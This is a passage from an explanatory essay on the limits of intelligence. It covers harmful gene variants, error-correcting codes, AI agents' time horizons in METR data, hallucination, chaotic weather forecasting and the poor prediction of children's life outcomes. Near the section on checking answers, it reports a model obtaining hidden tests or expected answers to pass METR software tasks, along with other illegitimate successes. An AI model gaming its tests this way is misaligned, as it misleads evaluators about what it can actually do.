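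A variant that harms intelligence might help with something else. Slate Star Codex considers an argument that compares people to a race car, in which improving one part makes another worse. The argument makes sense in theory, but people with high IQs don't seem to have worse health or shorter lives. Six of Chen's eight genes did affect other traits. In the case of *KDM5B*, the truncated copies were also associated with weaker grip and changes in bone density, so repairing it might improve several things at once. This gives Cochran's view some support, but the evidence comes from badly damaged genes, and milder variants may involve more trade-offs.

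The greatest uncertainty is that nobody has ever had a genome free of harmful variants, if the mild ones are numerous. If people have 100 on average, the luckiest of 8 billion would probably still have more than 40. The studies compare people with slightly more and slightly fewer flaws than average, and the model extrapolates that trend to zero flaws. The gain from having fewer flaws may shrink well before that point, perhaps because something else, such as skull size, becomes the limit.

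The studies suggest that repairing protein-coding genes would probably raise intelligence slightly. A gain of 15 points is possible if there are many mild flaws. Gains like those in the lower right of the table would require hundreds of harmful variants, mostly outside the coding genes, and the evidence for these is so far indirect.

### Flaws that everyone shares

Spell-checking can only find flaws that some people lack. Most mammals can make vitamin C, but people can't, because the gene for the last step is broken in all of us. A program that compared people's genomes would treat the broken version as correct. The flaw also explains none of the differences between people, so its *V* is zero, however much it harms us.

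The human brain may have many limitations of this kind. Nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second at best, millions of times slower than signals in a cable. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Some slightly harmful mutations may also have spread to everyone by chance when the human population was small. Studies of differences between people can't measure the effect of limitations that everyone shares, so we can learn very little from the figure of 1% about how far the average brain is from the best possible one.

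To find flaws that all people share, we would have to compare people with other species or with machines. Machines can have shared flaws too, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

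## Can a capable system correct its own errors?

A system can be more reliable than its parts if it repeats its work and compares the results. This removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a flaw that every attempt shares. How far a system can correct itself therefore depends on both the kind and the number of mistakes it makes.

### Shannon's coding theorem

Suppose a telegraph line carries only 0s and 1s, and flips one symbol in ten at random. The sender can transmit each symbol three times and let the receiver take the majority. The vote is wrong if two or three of the copies flip. If each copy is wrong with probability *e*, the chance of this is

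3 × *e*² × (1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³

so an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%. With nine copies it falls to 0.09%. But the line then carries only one useful bit for every nine symbols, and reducing the errors further in this way would slow the message down even more.

In 1948, Claude Shannon proved that the sender doesn't have to accept this slowdown. Every noisy channel has a capacity, the most mutual information each symbol can carry on average. For this line it is 0.53 bits, the same as for the informant who is right 90% of the time. At any transmission rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes, but no code can do this at higher rates. Slightly more than 1.88 symbols per bit is therefore enough for any accuracy short of perfection, if the sender encodes the message in long blocks.

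Such a code uses only a small fraction of the possible strings of symbols, chosen so that any two differ in many places. About a tenth of the symbols will flip, but the received string will almost certainly still be closer to the one sent than to any other in the code. The six overlapping questions about the boxes were a small code of this kind. Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not show how to build practical ones, and engineers did not get close to his limit until the 1990s.

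### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Shannon assumed that the sender and receiver make no mistakes of their own. In a computer or a brain, the parts that correct errors can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this harder problem in 1952 lectures that he published in 1956. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that a solution must exist because animal brains perform long chains of computation with noisy components.

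His method runs several copies of a computation side by side. After each stage, the results pass through gates that output whatever the majority of their three inputs say. If a gate itself fails with probability *g*, and its inputs are each wrong with probability *e*, then its output is wrong with probability

*g* + (1 − 2*g*) × (3*e*² − 2*e*³).

With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, an error rate of 10% falls to 3.3% after one round of voting, 0.8% after two and 0.5% after three. More rounds won't reduce it below 0.5%, because the last gate still fails that often. But errors no longer build up from one stage to the next, so the computation can be as long as we like. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) points out that if we then repeat the whole computation and take a majority vote, the error rate falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

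The gates must not fail too often. According to *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018), von Neumann's construction works if each gate fails independently no more than 0.73% of the time. Mathematicians later found that much noisier gates also work. In 1991, Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller found that the exact limit for three-input gates is one failure in six.

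Inputs that are barely better than coin tosses show where this limit comes from. If each is wrong 49% of the time, a perfect majority gate is wrong 48.5% of the time, so the vote raises the advantage over guessing from 1 percentage point to 1.5. A gate that fails one time in six loses a third of that advantage, which brings it back to 1 point, so its output is no more accurate than a single input.

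William Evans and Leonard Schulman later extended the result to larger votes, showing that gates with five inputs can fail up to about 23% of the time. Unger proved in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) that the limit for two-input gates is about 8.9%. These exact limits apply to circuits that use each intermediate result only once, though mathematicians suspect that Unger's holds for all circuits. Correction also needs extra parts, but *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes the number as modest.

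### When mistakes are shared

All these results assume that the parts fail independently. Suppose instead that in 5% of cases every copy of a system makes the same mistake, perhaps because they all share a false belief. Independent slips bring each copy's total error rate to 10%, as before.

| Copies voting | Wrong if all mistakes are independent | Wrong if half the mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
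| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Using nine copies of the system removes almost all the independent mistakes but none of the mistakes they all share, so a thousand copies would still be wrong 5% of the time.

Voting can even make things worse. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer to a hard question, a majority vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time. Voting selects the most common answer, so it helps only if that answer is correct.

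### Do errors compound in AI systems?

Many AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks one action at a time. If every step has to be right, the arithmetic is the same as for the Hendricksons' chain of nerve cells, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used this arithmetic to argue that systems that write one word at a time inevitably drift from correct answers.

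The argument assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it noticed and repaired nine mistakes out of ten, its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. So the important question is how often AI agents do recover.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) looked for evidence in data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and measures how often AI agents succeed at the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person.

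Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in the task. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = ½^(length of task ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 6% chance of completing a four-hour one. Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

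The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, and it was simpler. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering when they fail one.

People did better on long tasks than the model predicted. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant risk of failure would then give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also warned that the figures combine people of different abilities, and the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

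### Why is the 80% horizon so short?

The gap between the two horizons later seemed to widen. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The ratio was 0.09, much lower than Ord's 0.32.

Part of the gap came from the way METR measured it. METR has since added more tasks and corrected a mistake in its method, and the 80% horizon for the same model is now 49 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file in October 2026, to which the last column adds the ratio:

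| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

The margins of error are wide. The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 could be from 5 to 61 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because very few of its test tasks are that long.

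METR does not measure the 80% horizon directly. It fits a curve to an agent's results on all the tasks and then finds where the curve crosses 80%:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (length of task ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is (¼)^(1/β), so a flatter curve gives a lower ratio. METR (2026) found that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. Under the formula, an agent that can do hours of work should succeed almost every time at tasks that take a minute. If it succeeds at only 90% of them, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

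To measure the effect, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data to show success on every task under 15 minutes. This better record lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but nearly doubled its 80% horizon to over 2 hours, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to more than 0.2. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect, because its software had been penalising steep curves.

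Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it would take, and METR calculates that about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If a task listed as 15 minutes takes an hour, an agent that fails it will seem to have failed a short task. A rough correction changed the horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17.

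The gap is therefore real but smaller than the original figures suggested. Every model in the table, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a ratio below the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts.

### Do agents recover during a task?

A low ratio could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a model in which the risk of failure can rise or fall during a task:

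chance of success = e^−(length of task ÷ λ)^κ

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and λ sets the overall time scale. If κ is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's model, and if κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. A κ of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, close to several of those in the table. In February 2026, Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of constant risk.

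However, the risk can seem to fall even when it is constant on every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks, and half of the tasks of every length are easy. Overall, it succeeds half the time at three hours. At six hours it succeeds 39% of the time, more than the 25% that a single constant risk would give. This is because it fails nearly all the hard tasks by then and most of its successes are on easy ones, not because it has recovered from mistakes. In this example the ratio of the two horizons is 0.22, although Ord's model is true of each task.

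Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of METR's kind can rule out a risk that rises during each task, however accurately it is measured. Running each task twice provides better evidence. If the risk is constant, the chance that two independent runs both succeed at a three-hour task equals the chance that one run succeeds at a six-hour task. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time should therefore be half the 50% horizon for a single run, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. It would be less than half if the risk fell during a task, and more than half if the risk rose.

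Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no good evidence that the risk falls. For nine of the ten leading models on the newer set of tasks, the horizon for two successes was clearly more than half the ordinary horizon, which suggests that the risk rises. But this pattern disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The test also assumes that the proportion of hard tasks is the same at every length and that the two runs fail independently.

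Shared mistakes would also make the runs agree more often, and they seem to be common. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, was tested repeatedly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only about half of the tasks it failed at least once.

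### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Experiments that lengthen a single task avoid mixing easy tasks with hard ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each. In every round, the model had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. It had the plan and all the facts it needed, so it only had to carry out the plan without making mistakes.

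The models became less accurate as the rounds went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier rounds shown to each model. When the record contained more mistakes, the model made more new ones. Larger models could complete more rounds but were still affected by earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned at length before each answer mostly avoided the problem. The experiment is stronger evidence than METR's curves that errors can make further errors more likely, though adding numbers is much simpler than most software work.

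The same paper gives a formula for how far an agent can get if it never recovers from an error. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p* steps, which is about 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when *p* is 99.9%.

There is also some evidence that agents have become better at recovering from errors. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR read the records of about 60 failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. But agents still had trouble without clear feedback on whether an action had worked.

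### A million steps without an error

Von Neumann's method suggests that we could correct errors at every step instead of relying on the agent to notice them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Earlier tests had found that leading language models usually succeed with five or six disks and then fail completely as the number grows. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves. The researchers used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, and required every move to be right.

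The researchers divided the task so that each call to a language model produced a single move. The model received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so its input never included a long record that might contain mistakes. It returned its move and the new position, which went to the next call. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model that does not reason at length, and its error rate on short answers was around one in a thousand. Without correction, it would probably have failed within the first few thousand moves.

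For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct one wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + (*e* ÷ (1 − *e*))^*k*).

From this formula we can work out what the system would need for a 95% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right:

| Error rate of each answer | Lead needed (*k*) | Average votes per move |
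|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 13 | 22 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At an error rate of 0.1%, making the task a thousand times longer would raise the required lead from three to four.

Voting on each move is essential. If the model wrote out 1,000 moves at a time and got each one right 99% of the time, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so the system would need a very large number of answers before two correct ones could agree.

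The researchers also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often showed that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding them had little effect on the average error rate but greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. With a lead of three, the system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

For voting to work, the mistakes must have been largely independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain about ten mistakes, so this result rules out a large overlap but not a small one. In the full experiment, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, which suggests that some moves were much harder for the model than others.

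The experiment shows that language models can carry out extremely long tasks, but the task was unusually well suited to the method. Each move has one correct answer, so the system could compare answers by checking whether they were identical. Two good answers to a request for a computer program would rarely be identical. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, and that they chose the puzzle to test execution rather than insight. They also supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. If the strategy had been wrong, every call would have followed it, and voting would not have corrected the mistake.

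### Why language models state falsehoods

Some of a language model's mistakes come from missing information, which voting can't supply. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models would state falsehoods even if their training data contained no errors. In its first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles the data. It can learn spelling this way because the same patterns appear in many examples. But no pattern connects a person with a birthday. If a birthday appears only once in the data, the model has little to help it tell the true date from 364 equally plausible ones.

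The researchers used this to derive a lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should give the wrong date for at least about 20% of birthdays. The limit applies to models that give an answer instead of responding "I don't know".

Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but most tests give no marks for that. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, so a model that always guesses will score slightly higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. The paper recommends announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. A model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

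Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's own birthday three times, and it gave three different wrong dates. A majority vote could not have found the right date, but a system that detected the disagreement could have declined to answer or looked the date up. The error would be harder to detect if a model gave the same wrong date every time.

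### Do larger models make noisier mistakes?

If more capable models made mostly shared mistakes, voting would become less useful as they improved. Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by asking models the same questions many times and dividing their errors into bias and noise, which they measured as variance:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, a model that always chooses the same wrong option has only bias, while one that chooses a different option each time has high variance. The researchers define "incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance.

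The researchers found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but in several experiments, especially with harder tasks, they were less coherent. When the researchers trained models of different sizes on an artificial task, both kinds of error fell as the models grew, but bias fell faster.

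Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes less noisy. For example, a small model might have an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. Incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, although the large model is both less noisy and less biased. Averaging many answers would remove a quarter of the small model's error and more than half of the large model's. If real models follow this pattern, redundancy will remove a larger share of their remaining error as they improve.

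Averaging removes noise only if the system can compare several attempts before it acts. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't correct that mistake by making more attempts. The results also vary between tasks, so they don't show that bias will disappear. On the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, almost all of its error must have been bias.

### Checking the answer

A reliable check can correct mistakes that voting can't. Suppose a system solves a certain kind of problem only one time in five. If its wrong answers tend to agree, a vote will usually choose one of them. But if the system can test each answer, it needs only one success. If the attempts are independent, ten will include a correct answer 89% of the time, and twenty will 99% of the time. Checking an answer can also be much quicker than finding it. For example, it is quicker to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to find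 the two factors of 8,633.

The check has to be accurate, especially when most attempts are wrong. Suppose 20% of a system's attempts are correct, and the check passes all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. The first answer to pass will then be correct only 83% of the time, however many attempts the system makes. If the check passes only 1% of the wrong answers, this rises to 96%.

A system may also learn to pass the check without solving the problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes got hold of hidden tests or source code containing the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these runs, and that METR considered neither figure reliable. Metavert reports that METR reviewed other models' successes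 on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, although an automatic check would have passed them all.

For many important problems, there is no quick and accurate check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks requiring judgement that METR's tests now include. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Asking a model for a hundred designs would not have helped much without a way to recognise a good one.

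Errors are easiest to correct when they are independent and the answers are easy to check. If the errors are independent but the answers are hard to check, voting still works, provided the correct answer is the most common one and the system can tell when two answers agree. If the errors are shared, the system needs a check that doesn't have the same flaw, such as an experiment, a proof or a person who was trained differently.

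## What does randomness put beyond any intelligence?

A system that corrected all its own mistakes still couldn't predict everything, because some events seem to happen at random. People call events random for at least three reasons, and greater intelligence helps more with some than with others.

Some events involve chance in the physics itself. An atom of carbon-11 has a 50% chance of decaying within about 20 minutes. According to standard quantum mechanics, no measurement of the atom beforehand would allow a better prediction. Some physicists prefer theories in which hidden facts determine when the atom will decay, but even in those theories nobody can learn enough about them to predict the decay any better.

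Other events follow definite laws but are too sensitive to their starting state to predict. A die obeys the laws of mechanics, but a tiny difference in the throw changes the number that comes up. Better instruments would improve the prediction but never make it perfect, because, as Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* points out, nobody can measure a real starting state exactly.

A result can also seem random just because nobody has looked. The top card of a shuffled pack is already fixed, and anyone can identify it by turning it over.

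### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and nobody can learn anything about a toss before it lands. The best strategy is to say "heads" every time, which is right 70% of the time. Someone who says "heads" on 70% of the tosses and "tails" on the rest, as people often do in experiments, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A genius might notice the bias sooner than other people, but she has no advantage once everyone has noticed it.

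The same limit applies to forecasts that give a probability. If *f* is the stated probability of heads, the average Brier score is

0.21 + (*f* − 0.7)².

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25, a forecast of 100% scores 0.30, and the best forecast, 70%, still scores 0.21. A better forecaster can remove the second part of the formula but not the first. The first part is the irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor given the information it has.

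New information can lower this floor. Suppose the coin comes from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and the other half land heads 40% of the time. Overall, 70% of tosses still land heads. A predictor who can see which kind of coin it is will always be right about the two-headed coins and will be right 60% of the time about the others, which makes her right 80% of the time overall. Her best possible Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.12. A high-speed camera that measured the coin's spin as it left the hand might lower the floor much further.

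Irreducible error therefore depends on what the predictor can observe as well as on the event. It is also hard to measure, because when every known method predicts badly, the irreducible error may be large or everyone may be missing the same pattern.

### How fast chaos uses up precision

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless:

error after *t* days = starting error × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time)

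Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated that reducing the starting error to a tenth would extend forecasts by up to 5 days. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so a doubling time of about 1.5 days is reasonable for errors in large weather patterns.

With that doubling time, the gain from better measurement is

days gained = 1.5 × log₂(factor by which the starting error shrinks).

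Each extra bit of precision in the starting state extends the forecast by a day and a half, however clever the forecaster is. Measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more finely would gain about 15 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings, and measuring it a million times more finely would gain about 30. For the same reason, a controller needs a steady supply of new bits to keep a chaotic system under control.

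The formula sets no absolute limit on forecasting, but the precision required soon becomes unrealistic. Extending a forecast by a year would mean halving the starting error about 243 times, reducing it by a factor of about 10⁷³.

### Does weather have a horizon?

In 1969, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that weather can be forecast only a limited time ahead, and that no improvement in measurement could extend that limit. He reasoned that small features of the weather change faster than large ones, so errors in them also grow faster. Measuring the atmosphere more finely confines the remaining error to smaller features, where it takes less time to grow back.

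Suppose errors take 5 days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across. They take half as long, 2.5 days, to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and 1.25 days from 125 km to 250 km. If this continued forever, an error in the smallest swirl of air would take

5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days

to reach the largest features. Each improvement in measurement adds half as many days as the one before, and the total never exceeds ten. In Lorenz's own model, the horizon was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

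*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to the model is that it used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a kind of turbulence that may not be compatible with those equations. Zhang's team reports that studies with other turbulence models confirmed the theory, although it remains unclear how closely these models resemble the real atmosphere.

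Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with two of the most detailed weather models of the time. In the main experiment, they ran sets of ten forecasts whose starting states differed slightly. When the starting differences were as large as the current uncertainty about the atmosphere, the forecasts became as different from each other as randomly chosen weather states after 10 to 12 days. When the starting differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. Smaller features became unpredictable sooner, in under 3 days for those less than 200 km across.

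The growth of error closely followed a simple formula:

growth per day = (*a* × error + *b*) × (1 − error)

An error of 1 means the forecast is worthless. The term with *a* produces ordinary exponential growth. The constant *b* stands for the error that small-scale weather, such as thunderstorms, continually adds to larger patterns, so the error grows even if it starts at almost zero.

The last column of the table shows this effect in a simplified model, where every 1.5 days the error doubles and small storms add a tenth of today's starting error.

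| Starting error reduced by a factor of | Days gained if errors only double | Days gained if small storms add error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 14.9 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.9 | 5.2 |

Using its own fitted values, Zhang's team found that the gains would run out even sooner. After the first tenfold improvement, further ones might add only hours or minutes.

These estimates depend on the models being right about how errors grow. Small features may also matter less in practice than Lorenz's argument suggests. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors already present in the large patterns may often be the main limit on regional forecasts. Better measurement can reduce those errors more easily than it can reduce errors in every thunderstorm.

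The horizon also applies only to the weather on particular days. A forecaster can be confident in January that July will be warmer without knowing whether it will rain on July 14th.

### What AI weather models suggest

Neural networks now rival the best physics-based weather models while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. They learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, and repeat this step to forecast further. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who searches for past weather that closely resembles today's. The neural networks use a different method, so the estimate doesn't apply to them.

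Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used one of these networks, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week horizon. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. Repeating this many times lowered the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases, they adjusted the starting state to fit up to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

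Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim describe the forecasts as proof that such starting states exist, but leave open whether anyone could find those states in advance.

It is also unclear whether the adjustments corrected errors in the starting state or made it wrong in a way that compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather, the reduction in error peaked at only 21%, on day four. Vonich and Hakim later adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting state (*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, 2026). This improved the forecasts by a similar amount, so the improvement alone doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was at fault.

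Another difficulty is that AI weather models seem to lack the process on which Lorenz based his claim. Hassanzadeh and colleagues added tiny errors to the starting conditions of several such models. In physics-based models, errors that small grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the AI models they grew no faster than large ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four newer models that forecast probabilities.

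Hassanzadeh's team attributes this to the training data, which leave out small, fast features. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, each with a different time step. The network with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. The one with one-hour steps shows something like that growth, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days. Some of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds its own errors. But the researchers found the same trade-off in a simple artificial system with large and small features. Networks trained on both behaved more like the true system but forecast its large features less accurately.

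A network can apparently learn the average effect of thunderstorms on larger patterns without tracking each storm. This improves its forecasts but makes it poorly suited to finding out how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used has grid points about 110 km apart at the equator, so it can't represent individual thunderstorms. But the real weather that their adjusted forecasts matched did contain thunderstorms, so large patterns may be predictable more than two weeks ahead, though these experiments don't show that they are.

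### Predicting children's lives

No known equations describe people's lives, so we can't calculate a prediction horizon for them. We can only test how well people predict them with good data. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the design. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child, and 160 teams used data from birth to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

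The usual measure in such studies is *R*², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an *R*² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model using four variables chosen by an expert.

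The share of correct predictions would have made the teams' predictions look much better. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of families in the data the teams could see had faced eviction. Predicting "no eviction" for every family would have been right about 94% of the time without identifying any family at risk.

Six outcomes are a small sample, and they might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, trying up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, 2026). The median *R*² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in *R*² over a simple model that used a single variable was 0.01.

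| Outcome at age 15 | *R*² of the chosen model |
|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

Complex models predicted height no better than a simple model that used two facts a parent would know, the child's sex and relative height at age 9. Both scored 0.62. With sex alone, the best single variable, the simple model scored 0.33.

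### Why were the predictions so poor?

Some of the same researchers went back to ask the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of them in depth and interpreted their stories with the help of a standard way of dividing up prediction error:

total error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error comes from failing to find the best rule for turning the available information into a prediction. For the bent coin, it is the (*f* − 0.7)² term. Better algorithms and data from more families can reduce learning error, but they can't reduce the irreducible error while the information about each family stays the same.

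A survey that ends at age 9 could leave a high floor on prediction error in several ways. A parent may fall ill when the child is 12. The survey may never have asked about a helpful neighbour, or may have asked how often the parents argued but not what the arguments were like. In an earlier version of their paper, Lundberg and colleagues conclude that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

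That is plausible, but the Challenge does not show how high the floor is. The data covered only about 4,000 families, with 13,000 variables. Any pattern that involves a rare combination of circumstances would be almost impossible to learn from so few examples, and all 160 teams might have missed it. Their failure is good evidence about what people could do with those data in 2020, but weaker evidence about what anyone could ever do with them.

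Measurement may be part of the problem. Among the 484 outcomes, scales that combine several questions had a median *R*² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others. Combining the answers averages out some of their noise.

### Do larger data or language models help?

Larger datasets should reduce learning error, and some countries have official records on their entire population. Bigger samples tend to improve predictions, with diminishing returns, but the kind of information can matter more than the amount. Cantrell and colleagues describe a 2026 study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a large set of official records, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, which tax offices don't record.

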